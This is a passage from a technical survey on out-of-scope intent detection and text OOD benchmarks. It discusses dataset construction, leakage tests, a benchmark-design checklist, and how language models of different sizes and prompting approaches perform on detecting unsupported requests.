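Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to imitate such requests. It has 22,500 requests that the assistant supports, covering 150 intents (things a user may want done) in ten domains, and 1,200 that the assistant does not support. Paid crowd workers wrote both kinds under the same procedure, so the styles are similar. Workers wrote some unsupported requests by mistake, when they were aiming for one of the 150 intents but matched none. They wrote the others from prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four requests per prompt.

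Checking was laborious, and only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts turned out to be out of scope. Larson and colleagues also put all the supported requests from one worker into the same training, validation or test set, so that a classifier could not benefit from recognising a worker's phrasing. BERT labelled 96% of the supported requests correctly, but a threshold on its confidence caught only 52% of the unsupported ones.

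ROSTD adds unsupported requests to an existing dataset for an assistant that handles alarms, weather and similar tasks. Gangal and colleagues showed writers five examples of every supported intent and asked for sensible English sentences that fit none of those intents. Two other annotators then checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

Gangal and colleagues describe ROSTD as harder than held-out classes. It was harder for MSP, whose AUROC was 0.708 on ROSTD and 0.935 on the held-out intents of SNIPS. But their language model did better on ROSTD, probably because its out-of-scope requests also differ from the in-scope ones in background. Careful checking ensured that these requests were out of scope, but not that their style matched the in-scope requests.

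Tests that match writing style can still differ in how close the unsupported requests are to the supported ones. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) inspected 100 of CLINC150's unsupported requests and found four related to banking and none to credit cards. For a banking assistant, most of CLINC150's unsupported requests are therefore out-of-domain, such as a question about a television show, rather than in-domain, such as a request about a banking service the assistant lacks.

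To test in-domain requests, Zhang and colleagues took the 15 banking intents and held out five that resembled the remaining ten. For instance, the assistant could report a bill's balance but not its due date. They did the same with the credit card intents, and held out 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77 at random. The table gives recall (the share of unsupported requests that were flagged) and precision (the share of flagged requests that were unsupported) for RoBERTa with ten training examples per intent and a confidence threshold.

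| Assistant | Unsupported requests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (CLINC150) | in-domain | 86.4% | 72.7% |
| Banking (CLINC150) | out-of-domain | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Credit cards (CLINC150) | in-domain | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| Credit cards (CLINC150) | out-of-domain | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| BANKING77 | in-domain | 79.1% | 55.8% |
| BANKING77 | out-of-domain | 94.0% | 73.3% |

The precision figures exaggerate the difference for the two CLINC150 assistants, because each assistant was tested on 350 in-domain requests but 1,000 out-of-domain ones. The gap is still large after correcting for this. For the banking assistant, the figures imply that the detector wrongly rejected about 23% of supported requests in the in-domain test and about 9% in the out-of-domain test.

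Shared keywords explain only part of the confusion. Zhang and colleagues took the most easily confused pairs of intents and hid the five words they most often shared, but RoBERTa still mixed up most of those pairs. With "bill", "pay" and "due" all hidden, it classified a question about when to pay for water as the bill-balance intent, with a confidence of 0.84.

### Choosing the held-out classes by similarity

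Choosing held-out classes at random is still common. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) follows a typical procedure, treating a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known and repeating each setting five times. The Adjacent OOD test of Yang and colleagues also draws its held-out classes at random. The datasets change slowly too. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, a detector paper from July 2026, still uses CLINC150, StackOverflow and BANKING77.

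Choosing the new classes at random may produce an easy test or a hard one. *Text Meets Topology* controls the difficulty by having a language model, Claude, choose them from the class names and descriptions. In one version, Claude splits pairs of similar classes, so that machine learning might be known and computing theory new. In another, it holds out the classes that are least like the known ones, so that music might be new. A random split serves as the baseline. If a detector does well only when the new classes are dissimilar, it probably depends on a change of vocabulary.

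### Edits that hold the style fixed

Editing a text gives tighter control, because the original and edited versions share nearly all their words, but it is hard to make sure the edit changes the meaning as intended. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) had GPT-4 negate requests from three intent datasets. One result was "are there no restrictions for carry-ons on delta", which still asks about luggage rules and so belongs to the original intent. The paper fixed this by stating the negated intent first and having the model edit the request to fit it.

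Automatic checking helps, but its results also need to be checked. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used a language model to judge minimally edited questions, for example on whether the negation applied to the whole question. When people judged a sample on that point, they agreed with the model 77% of the time. The set tests question answering, but an edited set for OOD detection would need the same check, because a "new" request that still fits its old label is mislabelled.

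Careless edits can also change the style of a text. The antonym edits in *Text Meets Topology* turn "recent advances" into "ancient advances", but the same procedure adds typing errors such as "ntaural" for "natural". A detector could flag the edited text for its spelling or for its odd word combinations.

Language models can also write new requests cheaply from scratch. In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) had ChatGPT write unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, and found that classifiers missed them more often than ordinary unsupported requests. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports that machine-written texts lie close to one another in an embedding and relatively far from human ones. If a test compares generated requests with human-written familiar texts, a detector might therefore separate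 them by whether a person or a model wrote them. Having the same model paraphrase the familiar texts would remove most of this difference.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) avoids rewriting requests. Its language model receives a request and a short list of possible intents. For each training request, the researchers add a copy whose list lacks the right intent, so the correct answer becomes "out of scope". The request is worded identically in both cases, so the model cannot use the wording to tell them apart. The researchers use these pairs for training, but such pairs would also work as a test for any system that reads its labels along with the text. They would not work for a distance score, which would be the same for both copies.

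The reverse design keeps the meaning and changes the style. To test how well language models handle such changes, *aiXamine* (2025) includes 9,592 sentences put through ten transformations, including misspellings and archaic forms such as "doth" for "do". These sentences could also be a control for a detector of new meaning, which should score close to 0.5 on them.

### A class left in the reference data

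A matched test can still fail if the supposedly new class was part of the training data. This happened in the office-memo benchmark that Balachandran investigated, where the memos were in both the network's training data and the detector's reference data. The detector switches off random sets of the network's attention heads (the parts that combine information from different tokens), summarises the effect on the embedding in 77 numbers, and uses them to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

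| | New detector | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training and reference data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed and networks retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The new detector and the linear oracle both use the 77 numbers, while the two ordinary distances use the embedding. If memos were as familiar as the other classes, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A value of 0.326 means they lay closer to the centre of the reference data than the other test documents did. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining.

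The combination of a perfect oracle and a failing detector suggested a test for such leaks, which Balachandran calls a fingerprint. It flags a benchmark if

$$A_{\mathrm{oracle}}\geq 0.95\quad\text{and}\quad \max(A_{\mathrm{Maha}},A_{k\mathrm{NN}})<0.65,$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. A network trained on a class has learned to separate it from the others, so an oracle finds it easily. A distance score fitted to data that include the class treats it as familiar. A new class that is merely hard to detect should usually be harder for the oracle too.

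Balachandran validated the rule on four image classifiers, two network designs each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with leaks planted on purpose.

| "Unfamiliar" images | Cases | Better of the two distance scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classes, left in the reference data | 20 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| The same classes, removed from the reference data | 20 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Images from another dataset | 12 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

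The first two rows use the same networks and classes, so the difference in scores comes from the reference data alone. But the networks had still trained on these classes and learned features for them, so the high scores in the second row don't show that the detectors can find new classes. A fair benchmark has to remove a class from both training and reference data.

Both missed leaks involved cats, one with each network design. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, whose broad categories overlap with many of CIFAR-100's narrow ones. The 52 cases use only four networks, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, the detection rate of 18 in 20 would have a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. When Balachandran applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only the pair that had already caused the false alarm.

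The rule also gave no false alarms on 11 clean text and document tests. But when Balachandran applied it to the embeddings of the original memo benchmark, it flagged the leak in only two of five runs. The leak had been much clearer in the 77 numbers. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has no leak, and a developer should still check the list of training classes.

A test by Ascarate and colleagues, also from 2026, measures how many of an unfamiliar item's nearest neighbours are familiar. Balachandran's version of this index separated the planted leaks from the clean cases with an AUROC of only 0.52, compared with 0.995 for the fingerprint. The index can miss a leaked class that forms its own cluster, because the members' nearest neighbours are then mostly each other.

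Image benchmarks have had the opposite kind of contamination, with familiar objects in the OOD test set. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who found that more than half the images in some sets showed a known class. They released a hand-cleaned set called NINCO.

### One newsgroup held out

Balachandran repeated the corrected procedure on text. For each of three groups in 20 Newsgroups, this meant training RoBERTa five times on the dataset without that group. The table gives AUROCs computed from the embeddings.

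| Held-out newsgroup | Better of the two distance scores | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Macintosh hardware | 0.574 | 0.910 |
| Items for sale | 0.704 | 0.939 |
| Guns | 0.804 | 0.918 |

On the Macintosh group, all three detectors scored close to guessing, with 0.514 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.571 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.595 for the detector based on 77 numbers. An oracle trained on the same 77 numbers reached 0.882. The collection also has a group about PC hardware, and posts about Macintosh disks and monitors probably fall close to posts from that group. The fingerprint rule correctly did not flag this test, because the oracle scored below 0.95.

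The spread across the three groups is as informative as the low score, because the detector would look fairly useful if only the guns group were held out and useless if only the Macintosh group were.

### A checklist

These results, and the surface cues that make many cross-task pairs easy, suggest six steps for building a test of new meaning.

1. **Use one source and match the lengths.** Otherwise the score may reflect the publisher or the number of words. If lengths differ, the researcher can pair each unfamiliar text with a familiar one of similar length and discard the rest.
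2. **Run a length-only detector and a bag-of-words oracle.** If length alone does clearly better than 0.5, the match has failed. If the oracle scores very high, someone should read the words with the largest weights to see whether they are formatting or real evidence of a new topic.
3. **Remove unfamiliar texts that fit a known label.** A detector that accepts such a text is right, but the test counts an error. For this reason, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, dropped 1,207 images from one OOD set because they showed CIFAR-10 classes.
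4. **Keep the held-out classes out of training, reference data and threshold setting.** The memo benchmark shows how badly a leak can distort the result.
5. **Average over several splits and report the spread.** In Gangal and colleagues' experiments, the language model's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.059 on SNIPS, where the held-out intents varied, and 0.001 on ROSTD, where the unfamiliar requests were fixed.
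6. **Report semantic and background results separately.** An average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

### The checklist applied to NewsCategory

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* splits HuffPost into five familiar categories and 36 new ones. On this split, the AUROC is 0.602 for perplexity, 0.789 for MSP and 0.720 for the bag-of-words oracle.

The split does well on the first two steps. All the articles come from one site, and in a different split of the same collection, the average headline lengths differed by less than 0.2 words. The headline lengths in this split would still need checking, as would the publication dates, since a site's categories and house style can change over the years. The oracle's modest score suggests that no simple set of words is enough to identify the new categories.

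The third step exposes a problematic overlap between the familiar and unfamiliar categories. The five familiar categories are politics, wellness, entertainment, travel, and style and beauty. The unfamiliar ones include "Healthy Living" and "Style", and many of their articles would also fit "Wellness" or "Style & Beauty".

The effect on the score is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share $q$ of the unfamiliar articles really belongs to a known category and that the detector ranks them like any familiar article. These contribute pairs that it orders correctly half the time, so

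$$A_{\mathrm{measured}}=(1-q)\,A_{\mathrm{true}}+\frac{q}{2}.$$

If $q$ is 10%, a perfect detector would score only 0.95, and MSP's 0.789 would correspond to a true value of (0.789 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.82. Moving the near-duplicate categories to the familiar side, or dropping them, would remove most of the uncertainty. Uppaal and colleagues did this in their own split of the collection.

Both the classifier and the language model were fine-tuned only on the five familiar categories, so there is no sign of a leak. But this is a single split, and the familiar categories were chosen by frequency. A better test would draw five familiar categories at random several times and add one split that deliberately separates similar categories. Every split should have five familiar categories, because a classifier's confidence also depends on the number of possible labels.

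The last step affects the comparison between perplexity and MSP. Averaging this result with the one for SST-2 and IMDB, which is a background shift, gives (0.602 + 0.979)/2 = 0.79 for perplexity and (0.789 + 0.662)/2 = 0.73 for MSP. Perplexity would look like the better detector overall, although it barely detected the new categories. To measure background shift for this classifier directly, a researcher could collect articles about the same five subjects from another news site.

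### Where a perfect match is impossible

Some texts are not clearly familiar or unfamiliar. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that many utterances in recorded conversations fitted more than one intent, and the task is difficult even for people. Recalcati and colleagues describe the same problem with images. A scene classifier labelled a picture from the class "alp" as "mountain". Most users would accept that answer, but a conventional test would count it as a failure to detect a new class. They therefore treat classes as familiar or unfamiliar according to their meaning, not the dataset they come from. This requires a judgement about how similar two classes may be, and different judgements produce different benchmarks.

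Topic also shapes style. A newspaper's recipes contain lists of quantities and instructions in the imperative, and its match reports contain scores and surnames. A researcher could rewrite the recipes as ordinary news stories, but such recipes would never reach the detector in use. Rewriting can also create new mismatches. In Adeola's experiment with faithful rewrites, the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals.

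A researcher who can't remove the remaining difference in style can still measure it, for example by training an oracle on features that reveal little about the topic, such as punctuation, sentence length and the frequency of words like "the" and "you". If this oracle scores 0.55 on a split, style can explain little of a detector's 0.80. If the oracle scores 0.90, as it might with recipes, the detector may have recognised only the form of the text, and its 0.80 would be weak evidence that it could detect a new subject in an ordinary article.

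## Whether larger language models notice new meaning

Distance scores on pretrained RoBERTa embeddings missed most articles from new HuffPost categories, and even after fine-tuning they performed close to chance on the held-out Macintosh newsgroup. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and has at most about 355 million parameters. A larger model might solve this by representing finer differences in meaning. But the problem might instead be the scores, which may give too little weight to those differences however well a model represents them.

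### Llama embeddings at four sizes

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the first-generation Llama models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the vector of a text's last token as its embedding. For the far pairs, they used SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and texts made for other tasks as the OOD data. For the near pairs, they used the banking or the travel requests in CLINC150, treating half of the intents as known and the rest as new.

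On the far pairs, both distance scores had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size without fine-tuning. These are cross-task pairs, so the result is weak evidence that the models notice new meaning. The near pairs were harder. The table gives results for the cosine score, explained below.

| Model | Banking, AUROC | Banking, FPR95 | Travel, AUROC | Travel, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.887 | 73.8% |
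| Llama 13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.922 | 73.0% |
| Llama 30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.928 | 52.3% |
| Llama 65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 7.6% |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned on labels | 0.964 | 14.7% | 0.978 | 4.9% |

On this task, only the largest model did well without fine-tuning. The smallest model, one-ninth the size, did slightly better than that after being trained on the known intents. Ten examples per intent were nearly enough, with AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.982.

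After fine-tuning on the banking requests, RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of only 0.793 with the cosine score, which supports the view that small encoders are part of the problem. The quality of pretraining matters as well as size, because fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters also differed, with OPT reaching 0.932, Llama 0.964 and Llama 2 0.970. The evidence for the jump at 65 billion parameters comes from only two groups of requests.

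Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to write the name of the label after each text. When they added a classification layer instead, as in the RoBERTa experiments, distance scores became worse at detecting text from other tasks. How much fine-tuning harms the detection of new backgrounds may therefore depend partly on the training method.

### The explanation for cosine distance

The cosine score is a text's highest cosine similarity to any known text:

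$$S_{\cos}(x)=\max_i\,\hat z^{\top}\hat z_i,\qquad \lVert\hat z-\hat z_i\rVert^2=2-2\,\hat z^{\top}\hat z_i.$$

As the second equation shows, it ranks texts exactly as nearest-neighbour distance does with *k* = 1. Liu and colleagues attribute its success to the shape of the embedding space. The average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.999 in RoBERTa-large (an angle of about 2.5 degrees) and 0.47 in Llama 7B (about 62 degrees). They argue that similarities can't distinguish texts well when all the embeddings lie in such a narrow cone as RoBERTa-large's.

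This can explain only part of the result, because a ranking depends on the order of the similarities and not on their size. Suppose that every embedding consists of a long shared vector $m$ and a short individual part $e_i$ at right angles to it. Then

$$\cos(z_i,z_j)\approx 1-\frac{\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2}{2\lVert m\rVert^2},$$

so all the similarities are close to 1, but they still rank the texts by their individual parts. In the same study, pretrained RoBERTa-large matched Llama 7B on the far pairs with 20 Newsgroups, at 0.998. Without fine-tuning, cosine beat Mahalanobis distance in only four of the eight near tests. Its clearest advantage came when the fine-tuned model had one example per intent. Cosine then reached 0.905 and 0.910, while Mahalanobis distance, which needs enough examples to estimate a spread, stayed at 0.5.

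### The ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base

Earlier likelihood ratios needed a background model trained on damaged text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the original pretrained model instead. They fine-tune a copy on the ID texts, without labels, and compare the two:

$$S(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

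(They print the inverse ratio, for which a higher value means a less familiar text.)

The table gives AUROC and FPR95. The last row is the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses a much smaller encoder.

| Method | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, likelihood alone | 0.960, 16.8% | 0.912, 39.1% | 0.821, 53.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, ratio | 0.994, 2.3% | 0.993, 2.9% | 0.917, 38.4% |
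| Llama 2 13B, ratio | 0.994, 1.8% | 0.995, 2.8% | 0.915, 38.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance after training on labels | 0.998, 0.8% | 0.978, 12.0% | 0.982, 9.2% |

The ratio beat likelihood alone on all three datasets, but the 13-billion-parameter model was hardly better than the smaller one. On CLINC150, the ratio missed about four times as many new requests as the small encoder trained on labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that 150 labels provide a lot of information. The choice of background model probably also matters. The base model represents language in general, so phrasing typical of requests to an assistant also raises the ratio, and supported and unsupported requests share that phrasing. The good result on SNIPS comes from a single split, with weather and restaurant requests held out.

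The ratio also depends on unfamiliar text being ordinary language. On spam text messages, many deliberately misspelled, it lowered the 7B model's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.866. With a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for mathematics, it ranked general yes-or-no questions as more familiar than mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.130. Scoring the model's answer given the question raised the AUROC to 0.751.

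### Newer embeddings and different kinds of anomaly

Xiao and Fan's benchmark includes several kinds of anomaly, so it can show whether newer embeddings help detect new meaning in particular. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten label-free detectors. The BERT and Llama 3 columns both use averaged token vectors, and the Llama 3 model had extra contrastive training as an embedding model.

| Unfamiliar texts | What changes | BERT | Llama 3 8B | OpenAI, large |
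|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups: items for sale | new class | 0.549 | 0.601 | 0.518 |
| Reuters: all but two business topics | new classes | 0.803 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Abstracts from outside psychology | new classes | 0.482 | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| Wikipedia: average of five tests | new classes | 0.835 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| IMDB: negative reviews | verdict | 0.454 | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| SST-2: negative reviews | verdict | 0.543 | 0.696 | 0.676 |
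| Spam text messages | purpose and style | 0.518 | 0.866 | 0.654 |
| Enron: emails from other senders | writer and subject | 0.599 | 0.799 | 0.776 |

Llama 3 improved on BERT in every row, by 5 to 15 points for new classes and verdicts, 20 points for emails and 35 points for spam. The newer embeddings are better at detecting new meaning, but they improved more at detecting other differences. Size alone does not explain the improvement, because a version of Llama 3 without the contrastive training averaged 0.832 on the Wikipedia tests, about the same as the much smaller BERT.

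The anomalies in the six *TAD-Bench* datasets are spam, false claims, hate speech and offensive language, not new topics. On email spam, which is full of odd spellings and web addresses, a small embedding model reached an AUROC of 0.963, almost equal to the best result from a large OpenAI model (0.964). On hate speech and offensive language, AUROC rarely exceeded 0.6 with any embedding. In the toxicity tests by Ganguly and colleagues, moving from a Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with four or eight billion improved standard detectors only modestly.

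### Asking a model whether a text fits the labels

A developer can also give a language model the text and a list of labels, and tell it to answer "unknown" if no label fits, as *Beyond the Known* (2024) did with ChatGPT. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without training examples, instead instructs language models to choose the single best option, so it does not test whether they can reject every label.

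Unlike a distance score, the list specifies which differences matter. For instance, a horror review fits a list of verdicts but not a list of only "comedy" and "drama".

Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *AD-LLM*, measured how much the class names contribute by giving GPT-4o, a 2024 model, either the names of the familiar classes alone or the name of the unfamiliar class as well. The first column of results shows, for each dataset, the best of 18 detectors trained on familiar texts without labels.

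| Dataset | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, familiar names | GPT-4o, all names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.923 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| BBC News | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.992 |
| N24 News | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.990 |
| IMDB | 0.737 | 0.935 | 0.967 |
| SMS spam | 0.940 | 0.794 | 0.986 |

On the news datasets, knowing the names of the familiar classes gave GPT-4o no consistent advantage over the trained detectors, probably because topics already strongly affect embeddings. On IMDB, the names made a large difference because a review's verdict affects its embedding only weakly. Naming the unfamiliar class helped most on N24 News and spam, but developers can do this only if they can predict the new class.

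Example texts were not a reliable substitute for the names. Xiao and Fan gave the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 100 normal texts and prompted it to score others for any deviation in topic, style or meaning. It beat distance-based scores on the two sets of film reviews, with AUROCs of 0.731 and 0.821, but its performance was close to chance on the Wikipedia classes, where detectors using Mistral embeddings scored at least 0.85.

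Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the CLINC150 label list. Claude caught 85.6% of the unsupported requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained with an extra class for them. This comparison favours Claude because Claude was stricter overall. Based on their F1 scores, it wrongly rejected about 3.5% of supported requests and RoBERTa about 0.2%. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance caught 92.7% of unsupported requests while wrongly rejecting 5% of supported ones. With labelled examples and a better scoring method, a small encoder detected unsupported requests about as well as Claude or better. RoBERTa was also faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per request compared with about a second for Claude.

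Prompting has a clear advantage over a trained classifier when the labels change. Rodrigues and Vas split the intents between two imaginary apps. Claude labelled about 94% of each app's requests correctly when given that app's list of intents, whereas a RoBERTa classifier trained for the first app could not produce any of the second app's labels.

### Where the label list fails

Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, separately tested near cases, where a support ticket's queue was missing from the options, and far cases, where the text was a film review or a newsgroup post. The table gives AUROCs for a small prototype that compares the text with the listed options and for Mahalanobis distance on the encoder's embeddings.

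| Texts without a right option | Prototype that uses the list | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets whose queue was removed | 0.730 | 0.488 |
| Unsupported questions | 0.987 | 0.962 |
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 0.612 | 1.000 |

Removing a queue from the list does not change the ticket, so there was no difference for the distance score to measure. The prototype did better on those tickets without a larger encoder, which suggests that the distance score, and not only the model, caused the poor results. The prototype did much worse on the film reviews and newsgroup posts, so the two scores are complementary.

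Large models also struggled with the removed queues. Marín tested six Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 models on 300 tickets, with "None of these" among the options. Half the tickets had their queue removed. The best model made the right decision on only 21% of all tickets, so it abstained on at most 42% of those without a queue. The three GPT models chose a wrong queue with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 on 53% to 66% of the tickets without a queue, but on no more than 4% of the film reviews and newsgroup posts.

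The 42% limit also applies to the tickets whose queue was listed, so the queue names evidently did not show how the company sorts its tickets. Another queue may sometimes have seemed reasonable. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found a similar problem with reports of attacks. Three language models given no training examples had F1 scores of 0.03 to 0.09 on the category "Unknown", compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for models fine-tuned on the human coders' decisions.

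Language models also get worse at detecting unsupported requests when intent labels are broad or the list of labels is long. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) merged narrow intents into broader ones and varied how many labels the models received. Both changes reduced detection considerably more for language models than for a small fine-tuned encoder. An unsupported request can more easily seem to fit a broad label such as "account help".

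### Telling the explanations apart

A larger model may do better on a public dataset because its embeddings separate the classes better, because it can interpret the label names, or because its pretraining data included the test. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so current models could have been trained on its requests and their labels. Models can do well without prior exposure, however. The six large models made 89% to 94% of decisions correctly on a newer set of everyday requests, which Marín considers unlikely to be in any model's training data. A language model helped write that set, which may have made it easier.

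Researchers could separate these explanations by writing new requests with CLINC150's procedure after the models' training ended, then testing several sizes of one model family on both the original and new requests. RoBERTa came out shortly before CLINC150, so it cannot have been pretrained on it and would serve as a control for differences in difficulty between the two sets.

| Source of the gain | Expected result |
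|---|---|
| Better embeddings | On the new requests, a label-free distance score improves with model size |
| Knowledge of label names | With the same examples in the prompt, real names work better than codes such as "Label-17" |
| Test data seen in pretraining | The large models do worse on the new requests than on CLINC150, while RoBERTa does equally well on both |

More than one of these results could appear at once. A linear oracle trained on each model's embeddings would also show whether the scores are the problem. If the oracle improved with model size but the distance score did not, the larger models would be representing the new meaning and the score would be missing it.

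Existing studies cover parts of this design. Liu and colleagues varied the size of the model, Yang, Nian and colleagues varied the names, and Marín used new data. Arora, Jain and Merugu replaced label names with codes, but their prompts also contained written descriptions of the intents, which an experiment on names would have to leave out. With 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar requests in each set, an AUROC near 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 between the old and new requests would be clear.
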